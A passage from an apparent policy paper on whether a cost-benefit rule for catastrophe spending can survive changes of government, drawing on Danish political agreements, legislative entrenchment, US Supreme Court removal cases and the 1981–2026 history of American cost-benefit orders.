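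Denmark's 2012 agreement on its budget law, which sets ceilings on public spending and has no end date, is a harder test and a closer parallel to a spending rule. The finance ministry's *Oversigt over gældende forlig pr. 1. februar 2021* (Finansministeriet, 2021) lists five parties to the agreement, including the Social Democrats and their main rival on the centre-right, Venstre. The agreement had survived changes of government in 2015, 2019 and 2022 by the time of the ministry's *Oversigt over gældende forlig pr. 1. oktober 2023* (Finansministeriet, 2023). A new party, the Moderates, had joined it on entering government, as custom requires. Defence, like catastrophe policy, pays for protection that people hope never to need. Danish defence has rested on multi-year agreements since 1960, according to Christensen.

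The best-known breach concerned a 1993 agreement on schools. Pedersen reports that every party in parliament except the Conservatives had joined it. The 2001 election gave the right its first majority that did not depend on the centre parties, and Venstre formed a government with the Conservatives. In April 2002 the government proposed ending local councils' duty to offer pupils teaching in their mother tongue, although other parties to the agreement objected. The education minister admitted breaking a long-standing tradition, but the prime minister denied any breach, arguing that it had been enough to announce before the election that the government wanted changes. Under the existing rules, Venstre should have given explicit notice that it was leaving the agreement.

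The theory fits this case well. The bloc no longer needed the centre parties' votes, so it had less to fear from losing their trust, and its majority lasted until 2011. The Conservatives had never signed, so they had no commitment to break. A rule on catastrophe spending would face the same danger if a party left out of the negotiations later entered government.

The system survived the breach. In the 2007 campaign the Social Democrats followed the proper procedure by announcing that they would leave the school agreement if they won. Pedersen expected parties to respond to the new conditions by making fewer agreements or giving more of them end dates. Neither change is obvious in the later figures. Christensen counts 82 agreements in force in 2011 and 108 in 2023, though the boundary between an agreement and other political deals is vague. Most agreements in force in 2021 had no end date.

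Danish governments still reverse policy after elections. In September 2026 a new government cancelled a 2024 agreement on disability policy, which the responsible minister's own party had signed, because it wanted freedom to set its own policy (B.T., *Regeringen ophæver to år gammel handicapaftale*, 2026). It also plans to restore, from 2030, a public holiday that the previous government abolished, but only if employment first rises by as much as the abolition had raised it (Jyllands-Posten, *Regeringen tager fat på Arne-pensionen i år og bededag i 2027*, 2026). The government is thus keeping the economic aim of a policy it opposes, but the disability case shows that signing an agreement may not bind a party that wants to leave it two years later.

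Denmark's system would be hard to copy in a country where one party usually governs alone. Danish parties honour their agreements largely because they will need each other's votes again, and Pedersen notes that majority governments make considerably fewer such agreements. Two large parties could still sign an agreement on catastrophe spending and write the inputs into it. Britain's main parties shared a climate policy for more than a decade without a Danish-style agreement. But a party with a secure majority would lose less by abandoning the agreement, since it could pass its next budget without its rival.

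## Writing the rule into law and giving it to independent bodies

When a government does not need its rivals' votes, reformers usually look to the law instead of an agreement between parties. A state can adopt the CBA-plus-AWTP rule in anything from an office memo to a constitutional clause. These forms differ mainly in how hard it is for a later government to remove the rule.

### The ladder of legal forms

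The table shows the American ladder from bottom to top.

| Form | Who can reverse it | What they have to do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The office that issued it | Withdraw or replace it | Days to months |
| Executive order | The president | Sign a new order | A day |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it | Propose the change, take public comments, give reasons and defend them in court | Usually more than a year |
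| Statute | Congress and the president | Pass a repeal through both houses, normally with 60 of 100 senators, and sign it | Months, if the votes exist |
| Constitutional clause | Congress and the states | Win two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | Usually years |

Figures such as the VSL and the discount rate belong in guidance, because officials can update them there as evidence improves. But guidance is also the easiest place to weaken the rule, since few people outside the department would notice a lower risk estimate.

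An executive order applies to every department at once. As Shulman and Thornley point out, presidents since Ronald Reagan have used them to make agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. A president could similarly order that each budget request include every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. But Congress could ignore the request, and the next president could revoke the order on their first day in office.

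An agency that wants to repeal a regulation has to give its reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that would have put airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because regulators had not explained why they did not require airbags alone. A regulation containing the spending rule would have similar protection, but an agency can regulate only where Congress has given it authority, and no agency has authority over the whole catastrophe budget. Congress can also cancel a recently completed regulation by simple majority with the president's agreement, which makes a rule written in a president's last months easy to remove.

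A statute is the weakest form of commitment that would stop a new president from removing the rule alone. Congress could use one to settle the rule's inputs in advance, including which panel of forecasters to ask, but any mistakes would also last longer. One sensible approach would be to set the method and the choice of panel in the statute and let the panel supply the numbers.

Constitutional clauses are the hardest to change, but a text cannot stop powerful people from ignoring or amending it. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) examines why such clauses last. California's voters added a minimum level of school funding to the state constitution in 1988, and legislators have suspended it several times under an exception that requires a two-thirds vote. Germany added a limit on government borrowing to its constitution in 2009. In March 2025 its parliament exempted most defence spending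 from the limit, within three weeks of party leaders announcing the plan. The outgoing members voted a week before their successors took their seats, because the parties in favour were about to lose their two-thirds majority.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

Legislators who support the rule might try to give an ordinary statute constitutional strength by adding a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it. In Britain and the United States, such a clause generally has no effect.

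In Britain, Parliament can make or repeal any law by simple majority, including a law about how to repeal laws. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, cite Francis Bacon, who in 1622 denied that one Parliament could bind a later one. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. In autumn 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed three times to get that many votes, then set an election date by passing a short Act, which needed only a simple majority. Any government that controls the Commons could remove a British spending rule just as easily.

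American lawyers have a different argument because the US Constitution ranks above ordinary law. The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), imagine a Senate rule that prohibits tax increases. If the rule bound later senators, it would have the same effect as a constitutional ban. But the Constitution can be amended only through its own procedure, which involves the states, so legislators cannot create the same restraint by themselves. In 1879, the Supreme Court similarly held that Ohio's legislature did not bind later legislatures when it "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat.

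Posner and Vermeule think the rule against entrenchment has no good justification. They start with a law that bans bicycles from the park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later simple majority could seemingly repeal the two-thirds clause and then the ban. They answer that the clause can also cover itself, so that repealing either part takes a two-thirds majority.

A later majority could also evade the law without repealing it. If the law banned bicycles from a park, the majority could define recent two-wheelers as something other than bicycles, tell the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule are not troubled by this, because courts already have to spot evasion of tax laws and constitutions. Their answer works less well for a spending rule, because a judge who can see that a renamed park is still a park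 would struggle to tell whether a lower estimate of pandemic risk is an evasion or an honest revision.

One of Posner and Vermeule's reasons for allowing entrenchment comes close to catastrophe policy. If Congress wants to convince foreign adversaries that it will maintain a strong military, it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut, or it could station troops abroad, knowing that later governments would find it politically difficult to withdraw them. Later majorities might prefer the protected budget, but if the law forbids such a budget, today's majority will choose the troops and its successors will be worse off. Posner and Vermeule add that Congress already makes some laws less stable than usual by giving them an expiry date, so it should be able to make others more stable.

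Roberts and Chemerinsky replied to Posner and Vermeule at length in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Other critics of entrenchment, such as Michael Klarman, hold that today's majority is entitled to govern itself. Entrenchment could also let a bare majority pass a law that only two-thirds could repeal, so an advocate who planned to overreach would need a majority for just one year. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring two-thirds to pass an entrenched law, but a catastrophe rule with that much support would need less protection.

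The defence is of little practical help to anyone drafting a spending rule now. American courts have not accepted it, and Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute. They argue only that a later legislature would act illegally by passing a contrary law.

### Making repeal expensive

Legislators are not allowed to forbid repeal, but they can make it politically difficult. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment and question whether the law has good reason to restrict only formal entrenchment. For example, a pension programme gives millions of people a reason to vote to keep it, and a programme that leads companies to build factories gives those companies and their workers a reason to lobby for it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory that certain statutes become entrenched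 through the social movements behind them and the administrative systems that officials build to carry them out.

Catastrophe programmes have few such defenders, but a government could create some by having local water companies monitor for new pathogens, or by paying vaccine makers to keep factories ready.

Contracts can also make it expensive for a government to abandon a commitment, though they don't prevent it from doing so. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages after a change in the law broke its promises to several financial institutions. Most federal contracts give suppliers much weaker protection, because a standard clause lets the government cancel at its convenience and pay only for work done and the cost of winding down.

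The exit fee has to be large to deter a hostile government. If a programme costs $100 million a year, a new government that sees no value in it and looks four years ahead would save $400 million by cancelling. A fee of $200 million would still leave that government $200 million better off. A fee above $400 million would deter it, but would also deter a government that wanted to cancel because it had discovered a better vaccine.

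Functional entrenchment can also keep particular programmes going through contracts and beneficiaries, but it gives nobody a reason to defend the cost-benefit test itself. A mask manufacturer wants the state to buy masks whether or not they pass the test, and will oppose a switch to something that works better.

### What courts can enforce

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons that fit the evidence, but they do not redo the agency's analysis. Shulman and Thornley note that courts have used this test to strike down regulations that took too little account of cost-benefit results.

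Their main example from the Supreme Court is *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that it was, without considering cost. It later estimated that regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year and that cutting those pollutants would bring measurable benefits of $4 million to $6 million a year. The equipment would also remove soot, which raised the total benefit to at least $37 billion a year. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate.

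The ruling supports the spending rule less than Shulman and Thornley's reading suggests. They take it as a sign that agencies may not impose costs that significantly exceed benefits. But it rested on the word "appropriate" in one statute, and the majority said that the agency did not have to put a monetary value on every advantage and disadvantage. The ruling also restrains agencies that do too much, whereas the usual failure in catastrophe policy is to do too little. A court that applied it to catastrophes would enforce the spending rule's maximum but not its minimum.

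Anyone who sued over neglect would first have to establish standing by showing a concrete injury of their own that the government caused and a court could remedy. If a government cancelled Shulman and Thornley's package, all Americans would bear the extra risk alike, and courts usually leave complaints shared by the whole public to the elected branches. A company that lost a vaccine contract could more easily show an injury, but it would be suing to recover its own money.

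Judges also defer to agencies on uncertain science. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working assumption that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation, and said that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, but it largely kept its deference to their judgements of fact. An agency that chose the lowest published estimate of a risk and explained why would probably win a court challenge.

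A court generally cannot make an agency act unless a statute requires it to. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that judges may compel only specific actions that the law demands, so a duty to "protect the nation adequately" would be nearly useless in court. A duty to publish a list each January of all measures that pass the test would be much easier to enforce. The list would show voters and rival parties how far the budget fell short, though it would not fund anything.

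### Why a budget is harder to protect than a regulation

Most regulations stay in force until someone repeals them, but most American catastrophe programmes lose their funding unless Congress votes for it again. The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved, and Congress approves most of these programmes' money one year at a time. A programme with a 95% chance of being funded each year has only about a 60% chance of being funded ten years in a row.

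No court can order Congress to fund a programme. Even when Congress approves money, the department may spend it on something else, since Congress often provides a lump sum for many purposes. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to close a programme for disabled children and reassign its staff. An agency with a lump sum for "preparedness" could also drop its pathogen monitoring without court review.

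Congress could give a catastrophe fund permanent funding, as it does for Social Security, so that the fund would not depend on a yearly vote. But Congress could still take the money away through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Repealing a duty to carry out the cost-benefit analysis would usually need 60 Senate votes, so the government could continue to calculate how much it should spend long after the funding had ended.

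Congress tried to constrain its own budgets with the Gramm-Rudman law of 1985, which set falling targets for the deficit and required automatic spending cuts if Congress missed them. Posner and Vermeule call the law weak entrenchment, because a simple majority could repeal it but would have to override a process that ran partly outside Congress. Congress loosened the targets after two years and replaced the system in 1990.

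The process for closing military bases, Posner and Vermeule's other example of weak entrenchment, lasted better. Members of Congress agreed that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to pressure from local voters. They let an independent commission draw up a list, which took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. The method is attractive for catastrophe policy because the people who choose the measures are not the ones under pressure. But new pandemic measures, unlike base closures, would need Congress to vote them money, so the method would work only if the commission had a standing fund to draw on.

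### Rogoff's central banker

Governments can also hand a decision to someone who does not share their temptations. The economist Kenneth Rogoff set out the standard model of this in 1985, using monetary policy. In an example with invented numbers, a government wants zero inflation and output 2 points above normal. Its loss is the sum of the squared distances from the two targets. If prices rise one point faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, output rises by one point. Random shocks also move output, typically by 2 points.

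The government is tempted to surprise workers with inflation, but they see this coming and ask for higher wages. Inflation ends up averaging 2%, and output is no higher than normal. If the government instead hands the decision to a central banker who gives inflation four times as much weight, workers expect less inflation, so it averages only 0.5%, and average output is unchanged. The drawback is that the banker allows deeper recessions. After a shock of 2 points, output falls by 1.6 points instead of the 1 point the government would have allowed.

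| Who decides | Average inflation | Fall in output after a 2-point shock | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government itself | 2% | 1 point | 10 |
| A banker who gives inflation four times the weight | 0.5% | 1.6 points | 7 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 2 points | 8 |

Rogoff concluded that a government should appoint someone who worries about inflation more than it does, but not someone who worries about nothing else.

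The model applies only imperfectly to catastrophe policy. Rogoff's banker helps because the banker's priorities differ from the public's. A catastrophe board whose members cared far more about the future than citizens do would spend beyond the rule, which is what the public fears from longtermists. The board would need the public's values and a longer time in office. Its results would also be harder to judge. Anyone can check inflation every month, but if no pandemic occurred, people could not tell whether the board had prevented one or had been lucky.

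The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the commitment problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule or replace its central banker. How well delegation works therefore depends on how hard it is to remove the person in charge. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court changed how hard that is at most American agencies.

### Trump v. Slaughter

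Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* defines an American agency as "independent" if a statute limits the president's ability to remove its leaders for political reasons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was the model. It has five members with seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this protection after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner. Congress later created dozens of similar bodies.

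In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. That power includes writing binding regulations, ruling on cases inside the agency and suing companies on the government's behalf.

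Roberts valued the arrangement because voters then know whom to blame and whom to fire. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that continuity and stability are also constitutional values. She pointed out that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can get around a rule that both parties must have seats by firing every member from the other party, and can end any fixed term early. She expected dozens of commissions to lose their independence, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The next day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Court refused to hear an appeal from a former member of the board that protects the civil service.

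An American board that regulated dangerous laboratories or AI developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, and one that spent a catastrophe fund probably would too. A new president could therefore replace the members of either board at once, so neither would do much to keep policy stable when the government changes. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects that policy may swing more from one administration to the next.

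*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out some options Congress still has. It can take back powers it gave to agencies, although a president could veto the bill. It can also require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority of them to agree, which would usually take at least one minority-party vote. These two requirements slow an agency down, so they suit a body that might do harm by acting. They would backfire on a board that funds pandemic defences, because a hostile president could fire enough members to leave it unable to spend.

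Roberts accepts in a short passage that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work, and this is the most useful opening for the CBA-plus-AWTP rule. A body that estimated the risks, judged how far each measure would reduce them and reported to Congress might therefore keep its protection. It could not spend money, but it would control the inputs that a new government could most easily manipulate.

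The boundary is uncertain. Roberts cited an earlier decision that treated investigating and informing as possible aids to legislation. Yet Sotomayor's list of endangered agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. Congress would take less legal risk by placing an estimating body within the legislative branch, as it did with the Congressional Budget Office, than by placing it among the president's agencies.

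### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president who fills only the scheduled vacancies appoints two of them in four years. The president may remove a governor only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to fire a governor when he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook over an allegation, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board.

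In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that the governors' protection against dismissal without cause is constitutional, that courts can review a dismissal, and that a governor must first get notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The Court did not fully define "cause", but it set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The majority reasoned that without such a threshold, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would know this when they voted.

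The majority relied on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere. Congress founded the Bank of North America, and later the First and Second Banks of the United States, which private shareholders largely controlled. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as their successor.

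This is a clear judicial endorsement of delegation as a way for a government to bind itself, but it covers very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the general rule in *Slaughter*, and suggests that other bodies might need precedents from the founding era. A board for pandemics or AI has no obvious precedent from that period. Congress probably could not solve this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because the Court tied the protection to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve also has a budget outside Congress's control, and a catastrophe board without such a budget would still depend on Congress's yearly funding vote.

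Even Cook's protection may only delay her removal. In August 2026 the White House repeated the allegations in a letter to her, Michigan Public reported in *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). This time it gave her formal notice and three weeks to respond, according to FOX Business' *Trump considering renewing push to fire Lisa Cook from Federal Reserve Board*. Cook answered that the administration had no legal basis to remove her, ABC News reported in *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations amount to cause for removal.

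Politicians can also end an independent body without firing anyone, by letting its charter expire, as they did with both early US national banks. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, but the financial trouble that followed the War of 1812 persuaded even some former opponents that the country needed a central bank. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the extension of its charter in 1832, and after that charter expired the country had no central bank until 1913. A catastrophe board with an expiry date could be ended the same way.

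### Other constitutions

*Slaughter* follows from the American separation of powers, under which Congress writes the laws and a separately elected president carries them out. Britain has no equivalent obstacle. Parliament can give a board's members any protection from dismissal, as it has done in various forms for the Bank of England and the Climate Change Committee, and ministers must respect that protection while the statute stands. But a government with a majority in the Commons can usually change the statute, so the board's independence depends on how politically embarrassing the change would be.

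The European Central Bank's independence is written into the European Union's treaties, which can be changed only if every member state agrees, so an election in one country cannot remove it. A new government would find it very hard to abolish a catastrophic-risk board with the same status, but all 27 member states would first have to agree to create one.

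## The American cost-benefit rule from 1981 to 2026

Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of their major regulations. This is the longest-running test of a cost-benefit rule that rests mainly on presidential orders, which the next president can revoke in a day. The requirement has survived six changes of party in the White House, but agencies have followed much less of it since January 2025.

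The American rule differs from the CBA-plus-AWTP rule in two ways that limit the comparison. First, it applies to regulations, whereas most of Shulman and Thornley's measures would need money from the budget. Second, an agency should not adopt a regulation that costs too much for its benefits, but it does not have to adopt every regulation that passes the test.

### The orders of 1981 and 1993

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 told agencies to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), checked their analyses. According to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026), some early supporters saw the order as a way to fight regulation and others saw it as a way to regulate well.

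In 1993 Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with *Executive Order #12866*, which kept its core. An agency may adopt a regulation only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits "justify" the costs. "Justify" is looser than "outweigh", because agencies may also count effects they cannot quantify. OIRA reviews significant regulations, including any likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all left the order in force.

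In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, published in The Regulatory Review, Stuart Shapiro, who worked at OIRA from 1998 to 2003, gives some of the reasons the rule lasted. At first, many people who favoured regulation thought the cost-benefit test was biased against it. But as economists got better at measuring health and environmental benefits, the test began to support stricter rules, so both supporters and opponents of regulation could use it. It also gave presidents a way to supervise their agencies. Shapiro adds that when an analysis contradicted what a president wanted, the president's preference almost always won. The test probably had most influence on decisions that presidents did not care much about.

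### What a change of discount rate does

The orders leave the method of calculation to OMB, which sets it out in guidance documents called circulars. Circular A-4 covers regulations and Circular A-94 covers federal spending programmes. OMB cut its default discount rate from the original 10% to 7% in 1992 (Cordes, 2026). When it issued Circular A-4 in 2003, it told agencies to report their results at both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate approximates what private investments earn before tax, and the 3% rate approximates what savers earned on government bonds.

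The table shows what $1 million of future benefit is worth today at the rates OMB has used since 1992.

| Discount rate | Guidance that used it | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Circular A-94 (1992) and Circular A-4 (2003) | $508,000 | $34,000 |
| 3% | Circular A-4 (2003) | $744,000 | $228,000 |
| 2% | Circular A-4 (2023) | $820,000 | $372,000 |

A measure that costs $100,000 now and prevents $1 million of damage in 50 years fails the cost-benefit test at a 7% discount rate but passes easily at 3% or 2%. An agency that followed the 2003 circular would report the results at both 7% and 3%, and officials could cite whichever they preferred. If the same benefit came in ten years, the measure would pass at all three rates. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for a shelter that is unlikely to be used for generations than for a measure that pays off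 soon.

### The revision of 2023

In April 2023 the Biden administration proposed the first revision of Circular A-4 in twenty years. The draft replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates with a single main rate of 1.7%. The final version, published that November, rounded this up to 2%. The rate fell in steps for effects after 2079 and reached 1.1% by 2164, according to Bergeson and Hutton.

The revision also let agencies give more weight to costs and benefits that fall on poorer people. Under the recommended formula, a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for a household with half the median income as for one at the median, and 0.38 times as much for a household with twice the median income. A regulation that cost the richer household $5 and gave the poorer one $1 would therefore pass. Agencies could use the weighted figure as their main estimate. In some cases, their main estimate could also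 count benefits to the whole world rather than only to Americans.

OMB had asked nine outside experts to review the draft. One of them, the economist Glenn Blomquist, later compared the nine reviews in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). He concluded that most reviewers had opposed the central changes on discounting, weighting and whose benefits count, and that OMB had ignored their objections. He saw a near-consensus for a discount rate of about 3%.

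Blomquist's evidence is strongest on weighting. Eight of the nine wanted the conventional, unweighted figure to remain the main estimate, and the ninth, Christina Romer, did not say. His evidence is weaker on the discount rate, because OMB's final choice matched advice it had received. Kenneth Gillingham and Kip Viscusi both suggested 2%, and Romer suggested 2% to 3%. But almost all of the nine wanted agencies to test other rates as well, and the final circular gave higher rates little role. Blomquist acknowledges that he took part in the debate he was summarising.

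Several reviewers took a position on foreigners close to altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP). Joseph Cordes suggested treating worldwide benefits as an upper limit, then reducing them to what Americans would pay to help people abroad. Viscusi wrote that American policy should reflect American citizens' preferences rather than promote the welfare of the world. On this view, benefits to foreigners count to the extent that Americans care about foreigners, which is how Shulman and Thornley would treat benefits to future generations.

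### The reversals of 2025

Eleven days after taking office, President Trump's second administration ordered OMB to withdraw the new Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, in a single clause of Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The revision had taken seven months of drafting, peer review and public comment. It applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 but to most final ones only from 1 January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023), so it governed most final regulations for a month.

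On 8 April, the three-sentence memo *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then revoked the 2023 guidance on federal spending and restored the 1992 version. This circular is more relevant to Shulman and Thornley's package because it covers programmes that cost the government money. Its main discount rate went from about 3%, which included an allowance for risk, back to 7%. The change cut the calculated value of a benefit 50 years away by more than four-fifths.

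OMB received 4,492 comments on its draft of Circular A-4 but only 50 on its draft of Circular A-94, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025). Robinson suggests that companies fight regulations because they bear the costs directly, while taxpayers find the cost of any one programme hard to see.

Executive Order 14192 also changed the test. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must cover the new regulation's costs. For the rest of the 2025 fiscal year, total savings from repeals had to be well above the total cost of new regulations. The order makes no allowance for benefits. Suppose a laboratory safety rule would cost companies $50 million a year and prevent $500 million of harm. The agency could adopt it by repealing ten rules that together cost $50 million, even if those ten had prevented $600 million of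 harm and the public ended up worse off. If the agency could not find ten rules to repeal, it would have to drop the laboratory rule, even though its benefits were ten times its costs, unless OMB granted a waiver.

Trump's milder 2017 version required two repeals for each new regulation. Biden revoked it on his first day in office. The 2025 order exempts regulations on national and homeland security, so it might not apply to some measures against biological weapons or the theft of AI models.

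### The social cost of carbon

The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate in dollars of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It lets regulators include climate damage in a cost-benefit analysis. Much of that damage lies decades ahead, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. The first Trump administration put the figure at about $1 to $7, partly by counting only damage within the United States. Biden's administration used $51 from 2021, and its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the figure to $190 in 2023, using a 2% discount rate.

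On his first day back in office, Trump disbanded the group of officials who calculated the number. In May 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In eight years the official value of a tonne of emissions had risen at least 27-fold and then almost disappeared from federal analysis, and Congress had not voted on any of these changes. A figure for AWTP would be at least as vulnerable to such changes, because it would also depend on contested judgements about people not yet born.

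### Faster repeals

In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OIRA, issued a memo to speed up the repeal of regulations. It cut OIRA's review period from the normal limit of 90 days to 28 days for most repeals and 14 days for repeals of rules that were unlawful on their face. Fraas and colleagues report that the memo also drops requirements for regulatory analysis and encourages agencies to repeal some unlawful rules without the usual public comment. The memo does not have the force of law, as the National Law Review notes, but agencies have reason to follow it because OIRA reviews their work.

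The memo lets agencies claim some benefits of deregulation, such as greater private freedom, without quantifying them. A fair argument for this is that freedom is valuable and hard to price. However, the EPA soon used the difficulty of pricing health benefits as a reason to leave them out of the calculation.

### Fine particles and the endangerment finding

In January 2026 the EPA issued a regulation on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines, with limits less strict than it had earlier proposed. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, which cause early deaths. For about thirty years the agency had put a dollar value on such deaths, but this time it described the health effects only in words. It cited uncertainty about how pollution spreads, how many deaths it causes and how to value them. It still estimated the costs and savings for business in dollars. The agency plans to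 investigate its past methods and seek peer review before it publishes such estimates again.

Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a range, since leaving out the number gives the benefit no weight in the dollar totals. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) makes a similar point about the EPA's decision. The precedent is especially dangerous for catastrophe policy, because there is far less evidence about global catastrophes than about deaths from fine particles, which researchers have studied in large populations for decades. An agency that applied the EPA's standard to Shulman and Thornley's package would replace their $646 billion benefit estimate with a written description and still count the $400 billion cost.

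Clinton's order requires agencies to quantify effects only as far as they can usefully estimate them, and allows them to describe the rest. The agency can therefore partly defend leaving an effect unquantified. A catastrophe rule could remove this option by requiring agencies to publish a range and a central estimate, however wide the range.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the *endangerment finding*, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions and supported later climate regulations. When the agency proposed the repeal, it argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate these gases on climate grounds. If that is right, the agency cannot do so even where the benefits would greatly exceed the costs.

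Opponents began challenging the repeal in court on 18 February, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). By mid-August the court still had no timetable for hearing the main arguments, as Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both sources oppose climate regulation, and Menton fears that the delay could let a new Democratic administration reverse the repeal in 2029. The EPA meanwhile moved to repeal more greenhouse gas rules, although the courts may not let it abandon climate regulation entirely, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

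The legal form of each policy affected how quickly the new administration could remove it. The administration removed Circular A-4 in eleven days and Circular A-94 in 78, but it took almost thirteen months to repeal the endangerment finding, and that repeal could still fail in court. In June 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the administration's attempt to revoke Biden's stricter standard for fine particles, which is a regulation, according to *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026). The administration had changed the method for valuing clean air long before that ruling.

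OMB appears not to have written a replacement for either circular by early December 2026, so agencies still work from guidance written in 1992 and 2003. In March, OMB (2026) updated some of the discount rates attached to Circular A-94, but those rates are for tasks such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. The memo states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

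### A broken norm or a corrected one

Fraas and colleagues see the changes since 2025 as a break with a norm that both parties had kept for 45 years. They accept that earlier administrations also issued favoured regulations without adequate analysis, and that the Biden administration changed the guidance to support its social goals. But they think the current administration has gone further by undermining the system of analysis and review itself. Their criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan, because they published it in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, and because one of them, Viscusi, had also criticised important parts of Biden's revision.

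Shapiro also thinks that earlier presidents tried to respect the norm even when they ignored particular results. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of 2017, in which the two-for-one order essentially discarded the cost-benefit framework. The norm had therefore already failed once, but it survived, since Biden returned to it.

Supporters of the changes reply that Biden's revision had already biased the rule in favour of regulation. Using a low discount rate, giving extra weight to poorer households and counting worldwide benefits would all tend to make regulations look better. Shapiro agrees that the revision generally strengthened the case for regulation. The reviewers' objections to weighting also suggest that OMB had gone beyond settled practice.

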